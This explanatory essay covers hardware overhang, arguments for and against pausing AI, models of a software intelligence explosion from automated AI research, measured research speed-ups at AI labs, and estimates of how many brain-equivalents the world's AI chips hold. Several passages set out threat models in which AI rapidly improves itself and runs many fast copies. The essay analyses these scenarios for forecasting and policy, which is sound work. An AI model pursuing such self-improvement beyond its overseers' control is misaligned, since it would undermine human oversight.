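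So chess had an overhang about as large as the imagined breakthrough, but there was no sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. Programmers recovered the wasted computing power gradually, over decades. Chess is good evidence that software can fall far short of what the hardware allows, but it doesn't support the idea that the shortfall disappears all at once.

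Not all of the later progress was available in 1994, either. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano distinguishes better software from software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Hippke's test runs a new program on old machines, so it leaves out improvements that help only on fast ones. Programs built on neural networks can outperform conventional ones on modern hardware but do worse in the test. Leela Chess Zero, for example, needs about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s PC, and some old machines may not be able to run such a program at all. The gap between old and new software also narrows on very slow computers, which can't do much with any algorithm. Hippke guesses that the gap will stay below a factor of 1,000.

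### Pauses in other technologies

An overhang can also build up without any breakthrough, if AI development stops for a few years while chips keep improving. Other technologies also depend on a key input, so history might contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search for them in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The search looked for cases where an outside cause, such as war or regulation, paused a steady trend, and inputs that had improved during the pause then drove rapid growth back towards the trend.

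No good example turned up, though the land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. The record moved little until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it, and two years of extremely rapid progress followed. Speeds never quite returned to the old trend before progress stopped again. Cars like these also attracted little money, and somebody might have put a jet engine in one sooner if more had been at stake.

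Optical cables fit the pattern for a different reason. Their progress paused because the next generation needed three changes that worked only in combination, and performance caught up quickly once engineers had all three. AI Impacts sets this case aside because the pause came from the technology itself. But it is the more relevant precedent for the kind of breakthrough that Byrnes expects, because the gain could not come in stages. Even so, the cables only returned to their previous trend.

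AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After a temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, researchers resumed under strict guidelines. Investors and talented people also leave a field that looks blocked, and the people are slow to return. Finally, demand for the input may fall. This reason seems the most important for AI, because AI developers are the main customers for AI chips, so a ban on training would probably slow progress in chips too. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, are a negligible part of the market for jet engines. The historical record is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because probably very few of those technologies went through a long pause that then ended completely.

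### Overhang as an argument against pausing

In the OpenAI statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman gave overhang as a reason to build powerful AI sooner. He wrote that many people at the company saw short timelines and a slow takeoff as the safest combination, partly because an earlier start would probably mean a slower takeoff, "due to less of a compute overhang". He also argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place.

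The reasoning is that it can be worth losing time now to gain time later. A year in which very capable systems already exist may be worth more than a year beforehand, because safety researchers can study the systems directly and governments often act only when they can see a problem. If hurrying uses up the spare hardware early, progress will be slower once such systems exist.

A pause in training could add to the overhang if companies kept buying chips. Suppose governments stopped all large training runs for two years. If the computing stock kept tripling every year, it would be nine times as large at the end, and a developer with the same share of it could immediately train a model with nine times the compute. Training compute normally grows fivefold a year, so this jump would equal 1.4 years of growth and soon make up most of the delay. If additions instead stayed at their 2025 level of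 13 million H100e a year, the stock would grow only 2.3-fold, from 20 million to 46 million, and the jump would make up about six months. The smaller jump seems more realistic because a ban would reduce demand for chips. Even the larger one is far below a factor of 1,000. These estimates leave out software, which could also improve during the ban because researchers could still use small experiments to look for better algorithms.

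Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computing power might be smart enough to discover new algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter systems that think much faster than people. They see plenty of room for this, since a data center uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They add that if training is what requires so much hardware, the same hardware can run many copies of the AI as soon as training ends.

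Yudkowsky and Soares's point about training is hard to rebut, because developing AI faster doesn't prevent that kind of overhang. Their argument from thresholds is less certain, because it depends on how quickly AI can improve AI. They also doubt that a steady supply of smarter systems would help much with safety, because developers don't know how to make AI care about what they want and won't learn how just by building more AI.

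They add that Altman's reasoning proved hollow when he rushed to build far more computing hardware. That criticism of his motives settles little, but the reasoning does have a real difficulty. If the danger is a pause that lets chips pile up, buying chips and using them straight away does no harm, because the largest training run grows along with the stock. If the danger is a new algorithm, every extra chip adds to the overhang, even if it is already in use, because its owner can switch it to the new software. By Newman's figures, a breakthrough in 2026 would have 1,000 times as much hardware to run on as the same breakthrough at the start of 2022. Racing keeps the overhang from a pause small but increases the overhang from a breakthrough, so whether it is safer depends a lot on which is more likely.

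A pause could also cover the chips. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that Ord, a philosopher who prefers a moratorium to a pause, thinks countries could verify a halt through physical inspections, matched cuts in computing power or chips that report their location. In "Plan A", a scenario described by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, countries pause once AI outperforms top human experts, and use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. Rules like these would leave much less unused hardware when the pause ended.

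In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A pause at that stage would also begin with a very large overhang, because the chips used to train the system could start running copies of it as soon as the pause ended.

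Limits on chips would do little about the scenario Byrnes describes. If a few dozen H100e are enough to train such a system, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups and individuals worldwide to be able to do it once the method is known. Until then, the research would consist mostly of people playing with small models and publishing the results, which governments would find very hard to regulate. Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models could help researchers who are trying to replace those models, because they can say they don't like language models either.

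## The view that automated researchers could accelerate progress on existing hardware

A fast takeoff may not need an undiscovered algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects. Once AI is as good at AI research as the people who do it now, the chips that run it can do the work of a very large research staff. AI could then find hundreds of ordinary improvements, each worth a few per cent, much faster than people can. A software intelligence explosion can therefore come from small gains if they arrive quickly enough, without the single large, indivisible gain that the overhang argument depends on.

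The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines.

### From chips to researchers

Automated researchers could far outnumber the human researchers at frontier companies, who now number in the thousands. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips for running models can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much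 to run as today's models, and that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models would go to research, leaving none for paying customers.

The loop then works like this:

1. AI systems think of changes to algorithms, data or training methods, write the code and test the changes in experiments.
2. The developer builds the successful changes into its next model.
3. The new software delivers the same ability for less computation, or more ability for the same computation.
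4. The same chips can now run more researchers, or better ones, who go back to step 1.

Each step involves a lot of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists designing improvements, writing tests for the models, building infrastructure, catching bugs during training and merging the best ideas into the main run. A failure in any of these tasks can hold up the others.

Many technologies contribute to their own development. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. But people still do most of the work of designing chips, whereas AI might eventually do all the work of producing its successor. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. This faster growth makes little difference while AI does a tiny share of research.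 Once AI does as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's pace.

### The basic model

The usual way to model the loop comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help at any one time. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

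If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, E = C × A. Twice the efficiency means twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation and holding C fixed gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Efficiency now grows as a power of itself. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, r, the number of doublings of software efficiency that come from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Davidson's figure of 1.25 was for research spending, which buys chips as well as labour, so the figure for labour alone would be lower.

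The table shows what r does if β is 1 and software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 18 months | 8.5 years | 28 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 5 weeks | 6 days | 15 months |

If the returns to software research are below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

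Takeoff can be fast even if r is below 1, because r determines only whether progress keeps accelerating, not how fast it is at the start. Suppose r is 0.5, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, and automation multiplies a company's research labour by 1,000, from thousands of researchers to millions. Progress immediately speeds up by the square root of 1,000, or about 32 times. The thousandfold gain that would have taken 28 years now takes less than eleven months, even though progress slows throughout. This is an extreme case, because AI will take over research in stages and because the model has no inputs besides research labour. The result could be completely different if experiments need ever more computing power. Still, AI could improve a great deal before the feedback loop dies out.

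The model also counts researchers without accounting for how good they are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. But it is unclear how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is equivalent to, or how quickly AI research can produce such gains.

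### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values well below 1.

Ho and Whitfill used the volume of published research in each field as a proxy for research effort, and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. Both measures are weak. Ideas cross between fields, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that improved language models. The Transformer, for instance, uses a type of connection that came from computer vision. Software progress is available only as an average rate, so they had to assume it was steady. Computing power was also growing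 rapidly throughout, and some of the gains credited to research may come from innovations that would have been worth much less without it. That would make the true r lower, but most estimates of software progress leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make it higher.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power is given two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Over the same period, language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. This method ignores research outside OpenAI, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be somewhat higher.

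One common reason for doubting that r is above 1 is weaker than it looks. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin observes that Anthropic's research team grew from tens of people to thousands without a radical speed-up. But in the model, an exponentially growing workforce produces steady exponential progress whatever the value of r. For r to be above 1, software efficiency must have doubled more often than research effort did.

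Chan and colleagues then work out what the estimates would imply after full automation. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After 8.5 doublings the pace is ten times higher, and five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, reaching that pace takes about 17 months.

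A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time more than doubles their output. Ord's version of the equation limits λ to 1 to account for duplicated work. If r stayed the same, the pace would take about 23 months to rise tenfold with a λ of 1, and nearly four years with a λ of 0.5. So the speed would be quite uncertain even if r were known precisely. The calculation is cautious in that it starts from today's pace and leaves out any speedup from the sudden arrival of millions of researchers.

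The equation may also not hold at such speeds. Economists have tested it on growth rates of a few per cent a year. It implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress instantly, but researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some problems can only be solved after others.

### The length of a cycle

Taken literally, Chan and colleagues' numbers imply that efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so an infinite series of doublings fits into that time, and on a graph efficiency approaches a vertical line, or *asymptote*. The asymptote comes only two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite, and many people would say that the model stops working at some point. But Ord shows that the model runs into trouble earlier. By the ninth doubling,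 efficiency doubles in about sixteen days, yet training a frontier model can take three months or more.

Ord therefore divides the process into separate cycles, and calls the time each one takes the *generation time*. For AI to improve without limit before a fixed date, it would have to complete infinitely many cycles by then, because each cycle adds only a finite amount. That is possible only if the cycles shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on meet this condition because they never add up to more than two years, whereas the sum of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit.

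To see the difference, suppose every cycle takes three months. The first doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. Efficiency grows 1,024-fold in a year and, if the pattern continues, about 69 billion-fold in two. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but efficiency remains finite on every date.

If each cycle only doubles efficiency but takes half as long as the one before (three months, then six weeks, then three weeks), infinitely many cycles would fit into six months. Efficiency would grow without limit in that time. The tenth cycle would have to take about four hours.

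If the cycles can't get shorter than one month, efficiency eventually doubles every month. Growth is then exponential again, with no asymptote, but efficiency rises about 4,000-fold a year, compared with 16-fold for three-month cycles.

Ord expects something like this last case. As AI takes over more of the research, cycles shorten and growth is faster than exponential. Once cycles reach a minimum length, growth continues at a high but steady exponential rate, then levels off as the software approaches some limit. Some cycles are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite the program that directs its own work in seconds, but improving that program without changing the model would probably soon stop producing gains. Better ways of training a model take months to put into practice, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

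Developers may be able to shorten the slow cycles, though nobody knows by how much. They can improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, and they can train more efficiently to reach the same ability sooner.

An intelligence explosion could still be dangerous. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, every year would bring a decade of progress. But the result does show that accelerating growth doesn't always lead to an asymptote. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote.

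### Automation inside the laboratories

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and Wiblin reports that each employee was producing eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier. Research may not have sped up as much, because when code takes less effort to produce, people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

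The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests frontier AI models, has a simple model for converting code output into a speed-up for researchers. In its most basic version, the speed-up is 8 raised to the power of coding's share of a researcher's work. If coding used to be a third of the job, the speed-up is 8^(1/3), or a factor of two, and if it used to be a quarter, the factor is about 1.7. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a related distinction between research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training.

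AI systems complete much less of the work on their own, but the share is rising fast. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

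People still direct much of the work. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Anthropic also tested whether its Mythos model could suggest better research directions than its staff. AI systems judged Mythos's suggestion better in 64% of cases where staff thought they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where they thought they had chosen well. More recent models are still unreliable at ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of its standard for an employee.

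### How much faster progress has become

Measuring the speed-up directly is difficult. The obvious experiment is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without it. In February, METR (2026) reported that its latest attempt had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who remained probably gained less from AI than average, so the result was likely too low. Surveys can overstate the time saved. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate chart that would otherwise have taken days, but if nobody would have made the chart without AI, those days of work weren't saved. This is why METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI, as well as how much faster they worked.

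Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

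METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of 1.2 without AI, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, though Wiblin had suggested in July that it might. When Anthropic released Mythos, its index rose by six months' worth of progress in three months, then seemed to return to its old pace, as one would expect if Mythos was simply a much larger model. METR had several more months of data than Wiblin and could see inside the company.

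Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same document. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, although a factor of two sounds like a milestone.

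A larger disagreement concerns how much more productive researchers must be to double the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company thought that doubling progress would require making them roughly forty times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold figure, but guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. METR's finding fits the lower threshold better, since it seems unlikely that Anthropic's staff became forty times as productive within six months.

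Progress at twice the old speed could be the early part of a software intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. Each task that AI takes over adds research labour, so progress can accelerate during the transition to automated research even if it would slow afterwards. Chan and colleagues think the gains are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though newer systems are probably getting close. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

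### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project uses evidence like this to estimate when its "Automated Coder" will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In an August update, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again and gave most weight to a new method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

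Kokotajlo estimates the present speed-up at a factor of 2, between METR's experimental results of 1.04 to 1.2, which were probably too low, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which was probably too high. He expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

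The forecast date depends less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the speed-up were only 1.2 today, the same calculation would give 2029, and if it were 4, it would give late 2027. With Kokotajlo's own starting point but a doubling time of ten months instead of five, the date would be early 2030. Brendan Halstead, another author of the forecast, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible.

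The August update also makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In earlier versions of the model, new algorithms took effect at once, but in the new one developers must train an AI system with them before benefiting. Halstead suspects that the model still omits other sequential steps, and gives a 25% chance that, because of them, getting from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts would take at least six months. Very slow takeoffs may also be less likely than the model suggests, because it doesn't include AI speeding up chip design and production. Halstead thinks that including this would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

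## How installed computing power compares with human brains

A software intelligence explosion can last only while AI software still has room to improve, and Byrnes's scenario needs a lot of room. The human brain is the best available evidence of how much room there is. It can do a scientist's job on about 20 watts, and it learns the job in a few decades. If it does this with much less computing power than AI developers already use, better software should be possible. But nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match a brain, and even the middle of the range of estimates spans a factor of 10,000.

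### Four ways to estimate a brain

The usual starting point is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can, given the right software.

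Neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so the question is how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, not how many it performs. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in town is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might convince a builder that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it wouldn't reveal the minimum, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

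Carlsmith puts most weight on the *mechanistic method*, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between them. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, which makes the neurons on the other side more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the total traffic is roughly

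10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

Simple models use about 1 FLOP to calculate the effect of one of these spikes on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, and the range of 1 to 100 gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron fires takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the model is, which is also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Learning may fit within the same range, partly because synapses change more slowly than neurons fire, though Carlsmith is unsure about this. Other kinds of signalling, such as slow chemical messages, may matter to how the brain works but probably add little to the total.

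It is hard to decide which details of the brain a model can leave out. Some researchers have modelled a single neuron with a deep neural network, and at that level of detail a brain might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. Modelling every neuron may be wasteful, though, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work. The brain also had to fit into a skull and could never be redesigned from scratch as it evolved, so it may use more computation than its tasks require. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below the range more convincing than the reasons for going above it, but admits that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary.

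The *functional method* estimates how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina also has other functions, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output signals use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. These networks may use far more computation than the job requires, so Carlsmith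 treats the higher figures as weak evidence.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from the visual cortex, using an image-recognition program that takes about 10⁹ FLOP to label a picture. People can recognise around ten pictures a second, so the program needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the visual cortex uses only 1% of its capacity on this kind of task. That 1% is between 0.01% and 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and other choices give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

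The *limit method* starts from a physical limit called Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that runs on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP erased eight bits, the machine could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Matching a brain could take more than this, because in theory a computer can do complicated work while erasing very few bits, and the brain might do so too. Still, several of the experts were confident that it takes far less.

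The *communication method* measures how fast information moves. A computer with fast chips and slow connections spends much of its time waiting for data, and the same may be true of a brain. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) uses a benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts the links a computer can follow each second as it searches a large network. A brain can't run the benchmark, but it is already a network, so Grace counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link. With about 2 to 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, a brain scores between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The top-scoring supercomputer in 2015 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴.

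Supercomputers tended to have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS (traversed edge per second, a measure of communication), which would put a brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But this ratio comes from only eight machines, and AI chips may not share it. Paul Christiano, who also looked at communication, thought the brain seemed no better than an Nvidia V100, an older chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. These two communication-based estimates therefore differ by at least a factor of 100, and Carlsmith did not check either.

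Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Below, 10¹⁵ is the central estimate, and 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ are the low and high ends.

Much higher figures come from research on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce how it works. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which gives 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants in a workshop found most plausible. These figures are useful for someone who wants to copy a brain without knowing which details matter, but they are weak evidence of how much computing power an AI needs to do the same work in its own way. Eric Drexler compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar tasks and estimated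 less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Counting brains in the world's AI chips

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so at the central estimate one H100 equals one brain. The 20 million H100e that companies had bought by the end of 2025 have a combined speed of

20 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²² FLOP/s

or 20 million brains. Google's share was about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

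That total is already out of date. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend holds throughout 2026, annual additions will rise from 13 million H100e in 2025 to about 32 million, bringing the total to roughly 50 million by the end of the year.

| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brains in 20 million H100e | Brains in 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
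| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 2 billion | 5 billion |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 50 million |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Emulation, least detailed | 10¹⁸ | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Emulation, middle | 10²² | 2 | 5 |
| Emulation, most detailed | 10²⁵ | 1/500 of one | 1/200 of one |

Counting the chips' computing power more carefully changes these numbers only modestly, and matters much less than the uncertainty about the brain. The chips are twice as fast at 8-bit precision, and nobody knows what precision a brain's work requires. However, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running by the end of 2025, and chips achieve perhaps 40% of their peak speed. These last two corrections lower the estimate from 20 million brains to about 5 or 6 million.

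There are about 8 billion people, so even 50 million brains' worth of chips would be well under 1% of humanity's total. If each AI needed as much computing power as a human brain, today's chips could run far fewer AIs than there are people under the central estimate of the brain's computing power, but nearly as many under the low estimate.

An older comparison ranks computers much lower relative to human brains. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) estimated that all the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. They considered this roughly comparable to the maximum number of nerve impulses in a single brain, about 10¹⁷ per second. Dividing the two figures gives 64 brains, but they needed only a rough comparison.

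If an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, the same computers amount to 6,400 brains at Carlsmith's central estimate. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from the brain estimates, because Hilbert and López used a maximum and Carlsmith starts from how often neurons typically fire. Even at the older estimate of 10¹⁷, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to 200,000 brains. The comparison is rough because AI chips do simpler arithmetic than general-purpose computers, but that difference is far too small to explain the growth since 2007.

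Chan and colleagues arrived at 20 million automated researchers for OpenAI without estimating the brain's computing power. At the central estimate for a brain, the company's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 amount to only 1.7 million brains. Dividing their 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s among 20 million researchers leaves each with about 8.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than a tenth of that estimate. OpenAI has bought more chips since then, and the count of 20 million is rough, so the true figure per researcher could be several times higher. Chan and colleagues make a big assumption about running costs, but it is easier to check than an assumption about synapses, because developers can measure what a model costs to run and how well it works.

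### Hardware without the software

Early forecasters such as Moravec and Ray Kurzweil paid close attention to when computers would match the brain. Both knew that software was a separate problem, but Moravec thought computing power was setting the pace of AI. Grace asked when hardware comparable to a brain would cost $100 an hour, a price at which human-level AI would start to replace well-paid people. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power implied that this had happened before 2015, and Kurzweil's implied that it would happen by about 2019. AI was not replacing well-paid people by either date, so if their brain estimates were right, hardware alone was not enough.

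Grace's estimate from communication gave a date between 2022 and 2029, which looks much better today. It may have been right for the wrong reasons, since the prediction also depended on software being ready on time. Moravec could reply that software follows cheap hardware after a delay, because researchers need cheap machines to experiment on. That delay would be more than a decade, about as long as the overhang in chess. In AI, as in chess, software caught up mostly through years of gradual improvement.

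Memory is another limit. An artificial brain that had to store one byte per synapse would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. So although one H100 is fast enough to run a brain at the central estimate, it would take 1,250 to 12,500 of them to store it. If every H100e came with 80 gigabytes, 20 million of them could hold only 1,600 to 16,000 such brains. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that ran into this problem. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connections, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

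AI systems can avoid much of this problem by sharing memory. Thousands of conversations can run on one stored copy of a model, with a smaller amount of extra memory for each, whereas every person needs their own synapses. Today's models also do a lot of useful work with far fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) than a brain has synapses. Memory therefore limits how many *different* brain-sized minds the world's chips could run more than how many copies of one mind.

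A model too large for one chip also has to pass data between chips, which can leave them idle. Epoch AI therefore introduced an index in November 2026 that compares chips by memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The number of copies the world can run may therefore be growing faster than a count of brains based on FLOP/s suggests.

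### A lifetime of learning

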